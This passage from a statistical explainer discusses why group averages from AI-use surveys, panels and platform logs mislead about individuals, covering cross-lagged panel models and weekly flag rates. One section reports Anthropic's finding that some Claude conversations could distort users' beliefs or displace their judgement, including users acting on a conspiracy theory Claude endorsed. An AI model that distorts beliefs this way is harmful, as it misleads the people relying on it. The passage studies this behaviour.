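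### The disputed comparison of spreads

In the study's best-known result, shown in the last two columns of the table, the spread across individuals was 2.1 to 4 times as large as the spread across cross-sections, and 2.8 times on average. These figures are ratios of standard deviations, although the abstract describes them as a difference in variance. Fisher and colleagues inferred that only 68% of individual correlations fall within the range that should contain 99.7% of them according to the group data.

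Hamaker and Ryan (2019), in *A squared standard error is not a measure of individual differences*, objected that the two spreads measure different things. The spread across individuals reflects how people differ. A cross-sectional correlation, however, is an estimate of one population value, and such estimates vary partly because each rests on a limited number of people. Their standard deviation is known as the standard error. For a correlation *ρ* and a sample of *n* independent people, it is roughly

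*standard error = (1 − ρ²) / √(n − 1)*

The personality disorder study had 83 people and a correlation near zero. For those values, the formula gives a spread of 0.11 across cross-sections, and the observed spread was 0.09. For depressed mood and worry, the formula gives 0.06, and the observed spread was 0.08. Sampling error is therefore enough to explain most of the variation across cross-sections.

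The standard error shrinks as the sample grows, even if individuals differ exactly as much as before. With four times as many participants, the spread across cross-sections would roughly halve, so the ratio would roughly double. The contrast between 68% and 99.7% fails for the same reason, because a large enough sample would push the 68% close to zero.

A similar problem seems to affect another set of ratios in the study. Fisher and colleagues found that the standard deviations of single variables were 3.8 to 13.2 times as large at the individual level as at the group level. But an average of *n* people's scores varies only about 1/√*n* as much as a single person's score. For the 83 people in the personality disorder study, √*n* is 9.1, and the two ratios were 9.25 and 9.14. The ratios in the other studies are further from √*n*, some higher and some lower, but most are of the same order of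 magnitude.

The researchers answered in *Reply to Hamaker and Ryan* (Fisher, Jeronimus and Medaglia, 2019), whose subtitle refers to "temporal instability in cross-sectional estimates". The spread across cross-sections can usefully measure how much a survey's result would change if the same people had answered at another moment, but it does not measure how much people differ.

The ratio does have some value as a rough test of ergodicity. If everyone followed the same process, and each person supplied as many independent observations as there were people, both spreads would come only from sampling error and the ratio would be about 1. A ratio well above 1 is therefore evidence that people differ, but how far above 1 it is depends mostly on the size of the study. Even so, *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data*, published a year after the objection, and *Person, Population,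 Mechanism* both repeat the claim that individuals vary up to four times as much as groups.

The objection doesn't apply to the differences between individuals, because they don't depend on the ratio. Each person's correlation in the anxiety and depression study was estimated from about 130 observations, so sampling error alone would produce a spread of only about 0.07. The observed spread in the correlations between depressed mood and worry was 0.22, so most of it reflects real differences. If the individual correlations are roughly normally distributed, fewer than one participant in ten had a correlation as high as the cross-sectional 0.71. Applying that figure to a single participant would nearly always overstate how closely the person's mood and worry were related.

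### Later tests

In the six data sets, the average correlation differed in strength but never reversed. Mistry and colleagues reported reversals in brain scans of young people performing a test of self-control. Participants pressed a button to show which way an arrow pointed, but had to hold back if a stop signal appeared, which happened in 60 of the 360 trials.

Researchers correlated average reaction time with average brain activation across 4,423 participants. They then related each participant's reaction time on every trial to their brain activity at that moment. Within participants, reaction time had a statistically clear relation to activity in 13 of 14 brain networks. The exception was the basal ganglia network, which showed a clear relation across participants. In some other brain areas, the relation was positive in one analysis and negative in the other. The results also differed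 for three measures that the researchers inferred with a computational model, such as how long a person needs to cancel a response.

Part of the mismatch may come from how the researchers measured brain activity. They used the difference in activation between successful stopping and ordinary responding to compare people, and activity from trial to trial for the within-person analysis. The within-person results are also averages over thousands of participants, which hide differences between them. Participants who adapted their self-control well to the task had different brain-behaviour relations from those who adapted it badly. All the trials took place in a single session, so the study did not measure changes over months.

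People with mood disorders have higher average levels of cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress. But according to *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry*, a study that followed 30 people individually found large differences in how mood and cortisol were related. *Group-to-Individual Generalizability and Individual-Level Inferences in Cognitive Neuroscience*, a review, suggests that most processes in its field differ between people and change over time.

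*Toward a Psychology of Individuals* (Golino, Nesselroade and Christensen, 2025) introduced the Ergodicity Information Index, which quantifies whether a structure found in a population is likely to hold for individual people. Few existing methods could do this. A structure is a pattern among many variables, such as which items on a mood questionnaire rise and fall together. Across people, worry and sadness might rise and fall together while tiredness varies separately, but in one person sadness might go with tiredness while worry varies separately. Comparing one pair of variables at a time, as Fisher and colleagues did, could miss such a difference. Golino and colleagues pair the index with a search for generalisations that starts from individuals instead of assuming that the population's structure applies to them.

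Hamaker and Schuurman conclude from the work of Fisher and Golino that some people are similar some of the time, but that individuals generally differ at least to some extent. That rules out strict ergodicity, so another study rejecting it adds little. The size of the differences matters more to someone like the accountant, and it varies widely even among the pairs of measures in Fisher's data. None of these studies estimates how large the differences are for assistant use and reasoning.

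### How readers understand claims about groups

Researchers seldom check whether their results hold for individuals. In *Most psychological researchers assume their samples are ergodic*, Speelman, Parker and colleagues (2024) found that statements applying group results to individuals were common in all three fields they examined, and most common in cognitive psychology. They had predicted this because cognitive psychologists typically make claims about mechanisms that everyone shares, while clinical and educational psychologists focus more on whether a treatment or teaching method works.

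Such a statement may not be a mistake, because an author who writes that a technique improved learning may mean only that the average score rose. In *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions*, McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) tested how readers interpret such claims. They showed 588 laypeople and 244 psychology researchers the results of an experiment, followed by a typical claim about how "people" had judged something, and asked what percentage of the experiment's subjects the claim was about. Most laypeople and researchers took it to describe a majority. Most also thought it should describe a majority if it was used to support a general theory of how individual minds work.

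Published claims often fail to meet that standard. McManus and colleagues found claims in the literature that described only a minority of participants, sometimes a tiny one. They also used simulated data to show that a set of average effects can describe nobody. Suppose one user rates three assistants, A, B and C, at 10, 1 and 2, and another rates them at 2, 9 and 3. The average ratings are 6, 5 and 2.5, so a researcher could write that users prefer A to B and B to C, even though neither user has that order of preference.

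### Counting people

In *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data*, Craig Speelman and Marek McGann present pervasiveness analysis, or counting the people who show an effect, as a simple remedy for relying on the mean alone. They illustrate the problem with four made-up sets of results for 50 people who each take a test twice. In every set, the mean improvement is 57.36 points and a standard significance test gives a *p*-value below 0.001. All 50 people improve in two of the sets, but only 47 improve in another and 44 in the remaining one, where one person's score falls by 37 points.

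A teacher who knows that 44 of 50 students improved can roughly estimate the next student's chance of improving, which the mean alone doesn't show. Speelman and McGann add that researchers can combine counts from several studies, and that if a count includes many exceptions, they may look for a characteristic that separates those who improve from those who don't.

Counting works only if each person experiences every condition. If half the participants use an assistant and the others do not, nobody has two scores to compare. McManus and colleagues illustrate a further danger of comparing separate groups with a 1999 experiment by Michael Birnbaum, in which people rated how large a number was on a ten-point scale. Those who saw only the number 9 rated it larger, on average, than others rated 221. Presumably 9 made people think of small numbers and 221 made them think of three-digit numbers.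 Nobody who saw both would have ranked them that way. McManus and colleagues still consider separate groups better for many interventions, where one person may be unable to go through both conditions.

Even when each person is tested once with an assistant and once without it, a count of how many people improved can be badly wrong, because each score includes random error. Suppose an assistant raises everyone's result on a reasoning test by exactly 5 points, and the random error on each test has a standard deviation of 10 points. About 64% of people will score higher with the assistant and 36% will score lower. A researcher who relied on this count would report that the assistant had harmed more than a third of its users, although it had helped all of them equally. If the assistant had no effect on anyone, about half would still appear to benefit.

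*The individual-level precision of implicit measures* recommends reporting how uncertain each person's score is. The usual formula is

*standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − r)*

where *SD* is the standard deviation of scores across people and *r* is the test's reliability, meaning how closely people's scores agree when they take it again. The true score should lie within about two standard errors of the observed one in 95% of cases. The article cites a calculation for the Implicit Association Test, which researchers use to measure racial bias on a scale from −2 to 2. A version of this method gave a person who scored 0.30 an interval from −0.51 to 1.11. That person could have a strong bias, none, or a bias in the opposite direction, so counting him or her as biased would be little better than a guess.

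McManus and colleagues describe statistical tests of whether a count is higher than chance would produce. Such a test can show that some participants responded, but not which ones. To identify them, researchers have to measure each person repeatedly in each condition. In the invented example, testing each user ten times with the assistant and ten times without it would raise the share of users who correctly appear to benefit, from 64% to 87%, if practice and fatigue did not change their scores.

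## Surveys of AI users, taken once and repeated

A survey taken once can reach tens of thousands of people, but its results usually fit several explanations of what happens within a person. Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by surveying the same people again, in rounds called waves.

### Critical thinking and mental effort

Gerlich drew some questions from the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, a test in which people apply their reasoning to realistic scenarios. But none of the questions in the published questionnaire requires solving a problem. Participants rated themselves on things such as how often they check sources and how well they can spot fake news. A low score therefore means that someone reports few critical habits, though they may still reason well. Four of the eight questions concern information from AI tools, so someone who trusts an assistant and rarely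 checks it would lose points on those four even if they reasoned well in the rest of their life.

The negative correlation with AI use could arise because the tools lead people to check less, because people who check less use the tools more, or because of differences in age and education. Using the tools more could even lead people to check more, because they see more of the tools' mistakes, while lasting differences between people still make the correlation negative.

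Gerlich also reports that cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to outside tools, accounts for more than half of the effect of AI use on critical thinking (−0.25 of a total of −0.42). The calculation assumes that AI use increases offloading and that offloading then reduces critical thinking. With data from a single occasion, a model in which weaker critical thinking increases offloading, and offloading then increases AI use, would fit the same three correlations equally well.

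Some of the published figures are also doubtful. *Correction* (Gerlich, 2025) replaced a table that mistakenly duplicated another. In the new table, the education and residual figures for how often people engage in deep thinking still match those for critical thinking scores, although the two are supposed to be different outcomes.

The study's 50 interviews come closer to answering the accountant's question, because some participants compared themselves with their own past. Several worried that they were losing the ability to think problems through. Their accounts depend on memory, and public concern about AI may have influenced them.

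Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, collected 936 real examples of generative AI use at work from 319 people in office and professional jobs. For each example, the workers reported whether they had thought critically and whether six mental activities, such as analysing or judging ideas, took more or less effort than without AI. They tended to report less effort, especially if they had confidence in the AI. Higher confidence in AI also went with less critical thinking, while higher confidence in their own ability went with more.

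The effort ratings resemble Holland's individual treatment effect, because each worker compared a task done with AI to the same task without it. But the workers had to imagine one side of the comparison, and they rated their effort rather than their skill. Someone may put less effort into a report because she no longer has to format it, or because she has stopped reading it properly.

The link with confidence has several possible explanations too. Confidence may lead workers to stop checking, or workers who rarely check may stay confident because they rarely find mistakes. Easy tasks could also produce the pattern, because AI does them well and there is little to check. Because each worker described about three tasks, the results can reflect differences between one worker's tasks as well as differences between workers.

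### Daily use and depressive symptoms

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analysed an online survey of 20,847 people conducted in April and May 2025. About 10% used AI at least once a day. The survey measured depressive symptoms with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about the previous two weeks scored from 0 to 27. Doctors typically consider treatment at scores of 10 or higher.

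After adjustment for age, education, income and other characteristics, people who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it. Those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher, so the heaviest users did not have the most symptoms. The odds of scoring 10 or more were 29% higher for daily users than for everyone else. Without adjustment, 32% of daily users and 26% of other people reached that score, so most daily users were below the threshold and many people who seldom or never used AI reached it.

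Personal use was associated with more symptoms, but use for work or school was not. The association appeared among people aged 25 to 64 and was not statistically clear in younger or older adults. Adjusting for social media use made no difference. These details narrow down which users and kinds of use an effect might involve, but Perlis and colleagues state that their results fit depression leading to AI use just as well as AI use leading to depression, and that neither may cause the other.

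The same association could come from different kinds of users. One man withdraws from his friends as he talks to an assistant more, and becomes depressed. Another becomes depressed first, sleeps badly and talks to an assistant at night. A third has been depressed for years, and each conversation improves his mood for a while. He adds to the positive correlation between use and symptoms across people, even though he has fewer symptoms when he uses the assistant more.

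An overall association can also hide differences between activities. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found almost no relation between how often students used generative AI and their depressive symptoms (standardised coefficient −0.016). But students who used it to search for information had slightly fewer symptoms (−0.089), while those who used it for writing help (0.060) or for chat and companionship (0.039) had slightly more. Many students presumably do several of these things, so even with a correct estimate for "AI use", a student would not know which of her habits it applied to.

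### The cross-lagged panel model

A repeated survey shows which changes came first. Psychologists have mostly used the cross-lagged panel model to study whether two things influence each other over time. *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations* (Usami, 2022) cites a review of 270 articles in which this model made up more than 90% of the models used for this purpose.

Let *x<sub>it</sub>* be person *i*'s use of an assistant at wave *t*, and *y<sub>it</sub>* the same person's reasoning score. If the slopes stay the same from wave to wave, the model is

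*x<sub>it</sub> = α<sub>xt</sub> + β<sub>x</sub> x<sub>i,t−1</sub> + γ<sub>x</sub> y<sub>i,t−1</sub> + d<sub>xit</sub>*

*y<sub>it</sub> = α<sub>yt</sub> + β<sub>y</sub> y<sub>i,t−1</sub> + γ<sub>y</sub> x<sub>i,t−1</sub> + d<sub>yit</sub>*

The α terms are constants for each wave, and the *d* terms are what the model leaves unexplained. The β slopes describe how much each measure carries over from one wave to the next, and the γ slopes are the cross-lagged ones. A negative *γ<sub>y</sub>* means that, among people with the same previous reasoning score, those who used the assistant more went on to reason less well. A negative *γ<sub>x</sub>* means that people who reasoned less well went on to use the assistant more.

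Adjusting for the previous score only partly removes lasting differences between people. Suppose two users both score 60 in January. One usually scores 70 and had a bad day, while the other usually scores 50 and had a good one. In May they will probably be back near 70 and 50. If the person who usually scores 50 is also the heavier user, heavy use in January will appear to predict a decline by May, even if it had no effect. The cross-lagged slopes therefore mix differences between people with changes within them, as Ellen Hamaker, Rebecca Kuiper and Raoul Grasman argued in 2015.

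They proposed a version that gives each person a stable level of his or her own, known as a random intercept:

*x<sub>it</sub> = μ<sub>xt</sub> + I<sub>xi</sub> + x\*<sub>it</sub>*

*y<sub>it</sub> = μ<sub>yt</sub> + I<sub>yi</sub> + y\*<sub>it</sub>*

Here μ is the group's average at that wave, *I* is how far the person's usual level lies from the average, and the starred term is the person's departure from that usual level. The cross-lagged equations then apply only to the departures:

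*x\*<sub>it</sub> = β<sub>x</sub> x\*<sub>i,t−1</sub> + γ<sub>x</sub> y\*<sub>i,t−1</sub> + d\*<sub>xit</sub>*

*y\*<sub>it</sub> = β<sub>y</sub> y\*<sub>i,t−1</sub> + γ<sub>y</sub> x\*<sub>i,t−1</sub> + d\*<sub>yit</sub>*

The slope *γ<sub>y</sub>* now describes whether people who use the assistant more than they usually do later reason better or worse than their own usual level. In the January example, the intercepts account for the gap between a usual 70 and a usual 50, so that gap can no longer be mistaken for an effect of the assistant.

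How much this matters depends on how large the stable differences are. Cao (2026), in *The Random Intercept Cross-Lagged Panel Model as a Statistical Model*, derived the exact gap between the two models' slopes when the version with intercepts is true:

*B − F = (I − F) Ω (Ω + K)<sup>−1</sup>*

*F* is the matrix of true within-person slopes, and *B* is the matrix of slopes that the ordinary model would estimate from an unlimited sample. Ω contains the variances and covariance of people's stable levels, *K* contains those of their departures from these levels at the earlier wave, and *I* here is the identity matrix. The gap between *B* and *F* disappears if people have no stable differences or if their departures carry over in full.

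The formula can be applied to the invented population in which both measures have intraclass correlations of 0.6, habitually heavy users reason less well (−0.5), and people reason better when they use the assistant more than usual (+0.3). Suppose that a fifth of any departure from a person's usual level carries over to the next wave, that extra use slightly improves later reasoning, and that reasoning doesn't affect later use.

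| Link from one wave to the next | True within-person slope | Slope in the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Use to later use | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Reasoning to later reasoning | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Use to later reasoning | +0.10 | −0.12 |
| Reasoning to later use | 0 | −0.16 |

No one in this population has a vicious circle in which using assistants weakens their reasoning and weaker reasoning leads them to use assistants more, but a researcher who fitted the ordinary model would report one.

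### Why two waves are not enough

In the same population, people's use at one wave has a correlation of 0.68 with their use at the next. Stable differences between people contribute 0.6 of this, and departures from a person's usual level that partly carry over contribute the other 0.08. But a population with no stable differences, in which 68% of each departure carried over, would produce the same correlation, so researchers with only two waves of data could not tell the two populations apart.

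A third wave can show whether the differences are stable or only temporary departures that fade. If they are stable, the correlation between the first and third waves falls only slightly, to about 0.62. If they are only temporary, it falls to 0.68 × 0.68, or 0.46.

The problem is worse with two variables. Two waves provide ten variances and covariances, too few to estimate the 13 unknowns in the model with random intercepts. Three waves provide 21, and the model then has 20 unknowns. Cao proves that two waves are never enough for the general model and that three usually are. The exception is when some departures never fade, because a permanent departure can't be distinguished from a stable difference.

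Researchers with two survey waves can subtract each person's first score from the second, which removes any constant difference between people. They can then test whether the people whose AI use rose most also declined most in reasoning. But both changes cover the same period, so this test does not show which came first. One change per person is also little evidence of what is usual for that person.

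Sample size is a further obstacle. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) followed 24 people over several sessions with an AI system. The researchers considered that too few for a model with random intercepts, so they used an ordinary regression with a separate constant for each participant, which also removes stable differences between participants.

### The dispute over which model to use

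The version with random intercepts spread quickly, but many researchers still defend the older model. Their main argument is that many psychological theories are about long-lasting differences between people, which random intercepts prevent from contributing to the cross-lagged slopes. Hamaker (2023) sets out this argument in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*.

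The argument is partly persuasive for assistants. If ten years of heavy use slowly weakened people's reasoning, most of the damage would already be part of heavy users' stable levels when a one-year panel began. The intercepts would remove it, and the within-person slope could be close to zero. The older model would not isolate the damage either, because it would combine the damage with every difference that existed before anyone had an assistant, such as education.

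Part of the disagreement is about timescale, because a relation can reverse when the timescale changes, as it did for typing. In Usami's example, intense exercise can trigger a heart attack while it is happening, but regular exercise lowers the risk. Hamaker wants researchers to decide on their exact question and the timescale of the process before they choose a model, and to consider designs other than panels. The accountant wants to know what will happen if she uses her assistant more than she does now. The version with random intercepts comes closer to answering that, provided the time between waves is about as long as the effect takes to appear.

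That version also makes strong assumptions, including that people's stable levels are unrelated to their departures from those levels. Usami identifies this assumption as the main difference from the dynamic panel model, an alternative closely related to work in economics.

Even perfectly separating within-person changes from stable differences would not establish causes. Julia Rohrer and Kou Murayama argued in 2023 that within-person data are neither necessary nor sufficient for causal conclusions. A randomised experiment can estimate an average effect without such data, by comparing different people. Within-person data can't establish a cause on their own because something else may change in the same person at the same time, as when the accountant uses her assistant more because she is tired. A random intercept removes whatever is constant about her, so it would not remove changes in her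 tiredness. Rohrer and Murayama still regard within-person data as very helpful because they can rule out all stable causes at once.

### Companionship and loneliness

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, studied how loneliness and the social use of chatbots affect each other. Their panel, the largest on AI use with more than two waves, followed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year. Of the 2,149 people who took part in at least one of the four waves, 979 completed all of them (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). At each wave, participants reported how isolated they had felt over the previous four months and how often they had used chatbots for purposes such as conversation, company or advice on life decisions.

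The results depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and increased use was followed by increased isolation. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

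The difference may arise because chatbots make people feel isolated without changing their actual relationships. People's scores on the broader measure also varied less around their usual level, which left less change for chatbot use to predict. The lack of a clear result is therefore weak evidence that chatbots do no harm. The difference could also be partly due to chance, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

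Only 26% to 30% of participants used chatbots socially in any one wave. People who never did so provide no evidence about what happens when their use rises, so the evidence about changes in use comes from a much smaller group than the total number of participants suggests. Still, the finding on isolation agrees with the trial in which people who gave up assistants for two weeks reported less loneliness.

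*Living with AI Companions* surveyed Character.AI users in only two waves, with 1,182 people in the first and 439 of them in the second, an average of 12 months later. People who engaged more intensively at the start did not have clearly lower well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for initial well-being and later engagement. The standardised coefficients for this direct link were between −0.03 and −0.04, and none was statistically significant.

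The study's conclusion that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being depends on indirect paths. People who engaged heavily at the start tended to do so at the end, when heavy engagement was associated with lower well-being. The resulting indirect associations were −0.02 to −0.03. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which was associated with lower well-being, but the analysis took all three measures from the same follow-up survey. A user who moved to a new city during the year might see fewer friends, talk to Character.AI more and feel worse without the chatbot causing any of these changes.

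The panel's totals can also hide changes in individuals. Of the 331 people still using chatbots at follow-up, 173 had described some form of companionship at the start and 217 did a year later. The net increase of 44 could mean that 44 people began to treat a chatbot as a companion and nobody stopped, or that many more began and others stopped.

### A result that disappeared over time

*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) compared cross-sectional and longitudinal results for the same 3,533 Japanese adults, studied over six months. In the cross-sectional analysis, people who used ChatGPT to ask questions or seek advice were lonelier, and their loneliness was linked to lower well-being. This indirect link between ChatGPT use and well-being did not appear in the analysis of changes over the six months.

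One suggested explanation is that the effects may be short-lived. Stable differences between people would explain the results equally well. If lonely people have always asked for more advice, from ChatGPT or anyone else, a single survey would link loneliness to asking ChatGPT for advice even if a change in use made no one lonelier. An effect that took years to build up would also be hard to detect in six months.

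Among the other uses, organising data with ChatGPT was linked to higher well-being in the cross-sectional analysis, while programming with it was linked to a decline in well-being over time. Because the study covered seven kinds of use, some of these findings could be due to chance. But the results for advice differed between the cross-sectional analysis and the analysis over time, even though the people and questions were the same, which is a reason not to treat a one-time survey as a forecast.

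### Predicting problematic use

Some panels aim to predict which users will develop problems. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) recontacted 114 people a year after they had taken part in a five-week study, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025). The earlier study had asked 89 people to use an assistant for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others carried on as normal. The 89 became more attached to AI, but neither group reported becoming measurably more dependent on it.

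A year later, Suh and colleagues measured problematic use, meaning use that people find hard to control and that interferes with the rest of their lives. People who had earlier reported stronger motives for using AI, whether escape, company, entertainment or practical help, tended to score higher. Using AI to manage feelings and work through difficulties accounted for more of this association than how often people used it.

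The researchers measured problematic use only at the follow-up in 2025, so they could not tell whether it had developed during the year or was already present in 2024. Strong motives might have been a symptom of problematic use. The measures also overlap, because the original scale for problematic use includes turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety. Suh and colleagues dropped two of the scale's items but kept that one, so people who used AI to manage their feelings would score higher almost by definition.

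The results might still help a company decide which users to check on, since a good predictor doesn't have to be a cause. But they don't show what would happen if one of those users started using AI for a different reason.

### Sorting users by trajectory

Some researchers look for groups of people who change in similar ways, rather than calculating one average for everyone. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 305 users of Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, which employs two of the four authors. All had at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety when they joined. They completed questionnaires every two weeks for six weeks and again at ten weeks.

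On average, depressive symptoms fell by 0.93 standard deviations, which is a large improvement. The researchers then used a growth mixture model. Such a model assumes that the population consists of a few groups, each with its own typical path over time. It estimates those paths and the probability that each person belongs to each group. They found three:

| Group | Users | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid improving | 29 | 9.5% |
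| Improving | 129 | 42.3% |
| Non-responders | 147 | 48.2% |

The average improvement therefore described nearly half the users poorly. Grouping users by how they changed gives a new user more information than the mean alone, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot caused those changes. Everyone in the study used Ash, so there was no comparison group. People often join a study when they feel particularly bad and would recover somewhat anyway. Hull and colleagues acknowledge that natural recovery or a placebo effect could explain the improvement, though they consider it larger than either would usually produce.

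The label "non-responder" is misleading for the same reason. A woman whose symptoms stayed the same for ten weeks may have responded well if she would otherwise have got worse, and a man who improved rapidly might have improved just as much without the chatbot. Placing either of them in a group does not show how they would have fared without it, which Holland's definition of an individual effect requires.

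The three groups may not be three real kinds of user, because a growth mixture model can divide people into groups even if improvement varies smoothly from one person to the next. Among the two groups that improved, people who spent more time with Ash in a two-week period tended to improve more in that period. But feeling better may have made them more willing to talk, and the researchers had already used improvement to form the groups.

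### One slope for everyone

Suppose a panel avoided all these problems by running many waves, keeping nearly all its participants, removing stable differences between them and measuring everything else that changed. Suppose it found that when people use an assistant more than usual, their reasoning at the next wave is slightly better, with a slope of +0.10. The accountant would still not know her own slope, because +0.10 is an average across participants.

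The standard model gives each person their own intercepts, *I<sub>xi</sub>* and *I<sub>yi</sub>* (the subscript *i* denotes the person), but uses the same slope, *γ<sub>y</sub>*, for everyone. It therefore allows people to differ in their usual levels but assumes that they all react alike. Like the pooled correlation, this single slope can hide opposite reactions among users.

Researchers can also let the slopes differ between users, but then they need enough measurements of each person to estimate that person's slope. A four-wave panel has only three transitions between waves, far too few to distinguish one user's slope from chance variation. This is a main reason for measuring people daily or more often.

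The average also applies only to the interval between waves. Even if everyone reacted alike, the slope would predict little about her next score. In the invented population, use and reasoning at one wave together explain only about 6% of the variation in how far people's reasoning at the next wave departs from its usual level. The rest comes from influences outside the model.

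## Conversation logs: platform totals and single users' histories

Companies that run assistants keep dated records of what users type and what the assistant replies. These logs don't depend on what people remember or admit to in a survey, and they may cover the same person for months. A company can use them to calculate totals across millions of users, or a researcher can read one user's history from start to finish.

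### What platform totals count

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab searched over 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs of emotional use. They had a language model answer up to 25 questions about each conversation, such as whether the user seemed lonely or the assistant used a pet name, and no human read the conversations. The researchers focused on people who talk to ChatGPT aloud, and compared a random sample of these voice users with "power users", who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on at least one day.

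Among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, most showed a given sign of emotional use rarely or never, while a small number showed it in more than half of their conversations.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for ChatGPT as a whole:

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
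| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

According to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. The first rate therefore equals 560,000 people a week and each of the others 1.2 million, with some people in more than one group. If users with signs of psychosis or mania write as many messages as everyone else, roughly one in seven of their messages contains such signs.

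OpenAI warns that its system also flags people who have no such problem. Suppose that 500 of every million users are in crisis, and that the system flags 400 of them. Suppose it also wrongly flags 0.03% of the other users, or about 300 people. The published rate would be 0.07%, and three in seven of the flagged users would not be in crisis.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's researchers (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025, counting conversations instead of users. They looked for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with Claude's, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions and actions to it. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

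Of the three severe problems, potential to distort beliefs was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. The model's ratings fell within one level of human ratings in over 95% of test cases. This is less reassuring for the severe category, because "moderate" and "severe" are only one level apart.

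Sharma and colleagues mostly measured how a conversation could affect a user. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that the user had actually adopted distorted beliefs, such as acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. They consider their estimates of actual harm a likely lower bound, because users who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

For privacy reasons, the researchers examined each conversation separately, without following users from one to the next. If 8 of 10,000 conversations are severe, those eight may come from eight different people or all from one person.

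### The arithmetic of a weekly rate

OpenAI's figures do count users, but only within a single week, and the company did not report how many of the same users reappear the following week. Suppose a platform flags 1% of its users every week, and the same people use it all year. At least three patterns would produce that rate:

| Pattern | Users flagged at least once in a year | Share of one week's flagged users who are flagged again the next week |
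|---|---|---|
| The same 1% every week | 1% | 100% |
| Ten-week episodes, each in a different user | about 6% | 90% |
| Every user has a 1% chance each week | 41% | 1% |

In the ten-week pattern, a tenth of the flagged users recover each week and the same number of new users replace them. The year's total is therefore the initial 1% plus 51 weekly additions of 0.1%. In the last pattern, each user has a 0.99 chance of avoiding a flag in any given week. The chance of avoiding one all year is 0.99<sup>52</sup>, or about 0.59, so about 41% of users have at least one flag. Each user would be flagged about once in 100 weeks.

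The weekly rate is the average of all users' own probabilities, and it doesn't show how those probabilities vary between users. The intraclass correlation is 1 in the first pattern, where all the variation lies between people, and 0 in the last. Under the first pattern, the accountant's own weekly risk is either zero or 100%. If she reads the 1% as her own risk, she commits the ecological fallacy unless the last pattern holds.

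If the same 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, a weekly rate of 0.07% could mean anything from 560,000 people showing signs of psychosis or mania all year to about 29 million showing them at some point in the year. Neither extreme is likely. OpenAI could narrow the range by publishing the figure in the table's last column, the share of flagged users who are flagged again a week later. False alarms would make that figure harder to interpret too. Random errors would make the problem look more fleeting than it is, but a novelist who writes about psychosis every day might be flagged every week, which would make it look more persistent.

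### Rising rates and new users

A rate can also rise without any user changing. Suppose a platform has a million users, and flags 1% of them each week. Another million people then join, of whom it flags 3%. The overall rate becomes

*0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 3% = 2%*

The rate has doubled, although no existing user is better or worse off. Even if the original users improved and their rate fell to 0.8%, the overall rate would still rise to 1.9%. The overall rate also rises when healthy users leave the platform.

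*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) showed this happening with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, using two samples of conversations from April to September 2024. One contained about 1,000 conversations from each day. The other contained every conversation of 11,905 people who had probably just started using Copilot, since none had used it in the previous three months. In the daily samples, users' messages became about 1.5 times as complex, measured by sentence length, and simple factual questions fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of conversations. These changes made it look as if people were learning to use Copilot for harder work.

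Individual users had changed far less, with the complexity of their messages rising by only 6% to 10%. Conversations grew longer in the daily samples but became shorter over time among moderately active users. People who joined later behaved differently from the start, and their arrival produced most of the overall trend. The most active users wrote more complex messages than others from early on, so comparing heavy and light users would have exaggerated how much people learn through practice.

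Hicke and Tomlinson point out that their results for individuals are still averages, so opposite changes in different users could have cancelled out. They also measured habits of use, not well-being or skill, and a user can keep the same habits for six months while her ability to work alone declines.

Sharma and colleagues could not rule out that the mix of users in their data had changed. Claude's ordinary logs are kept for only a limited time, so they studied trends in over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe potential for harm became more common in these conversations. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase. But more vulnerable people may have begun to leave ratings, or users may have become more willing to reveal their problems. As models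 improved, people may also have had fewer simple failures to complain about, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of those rated.

### A trend for each user

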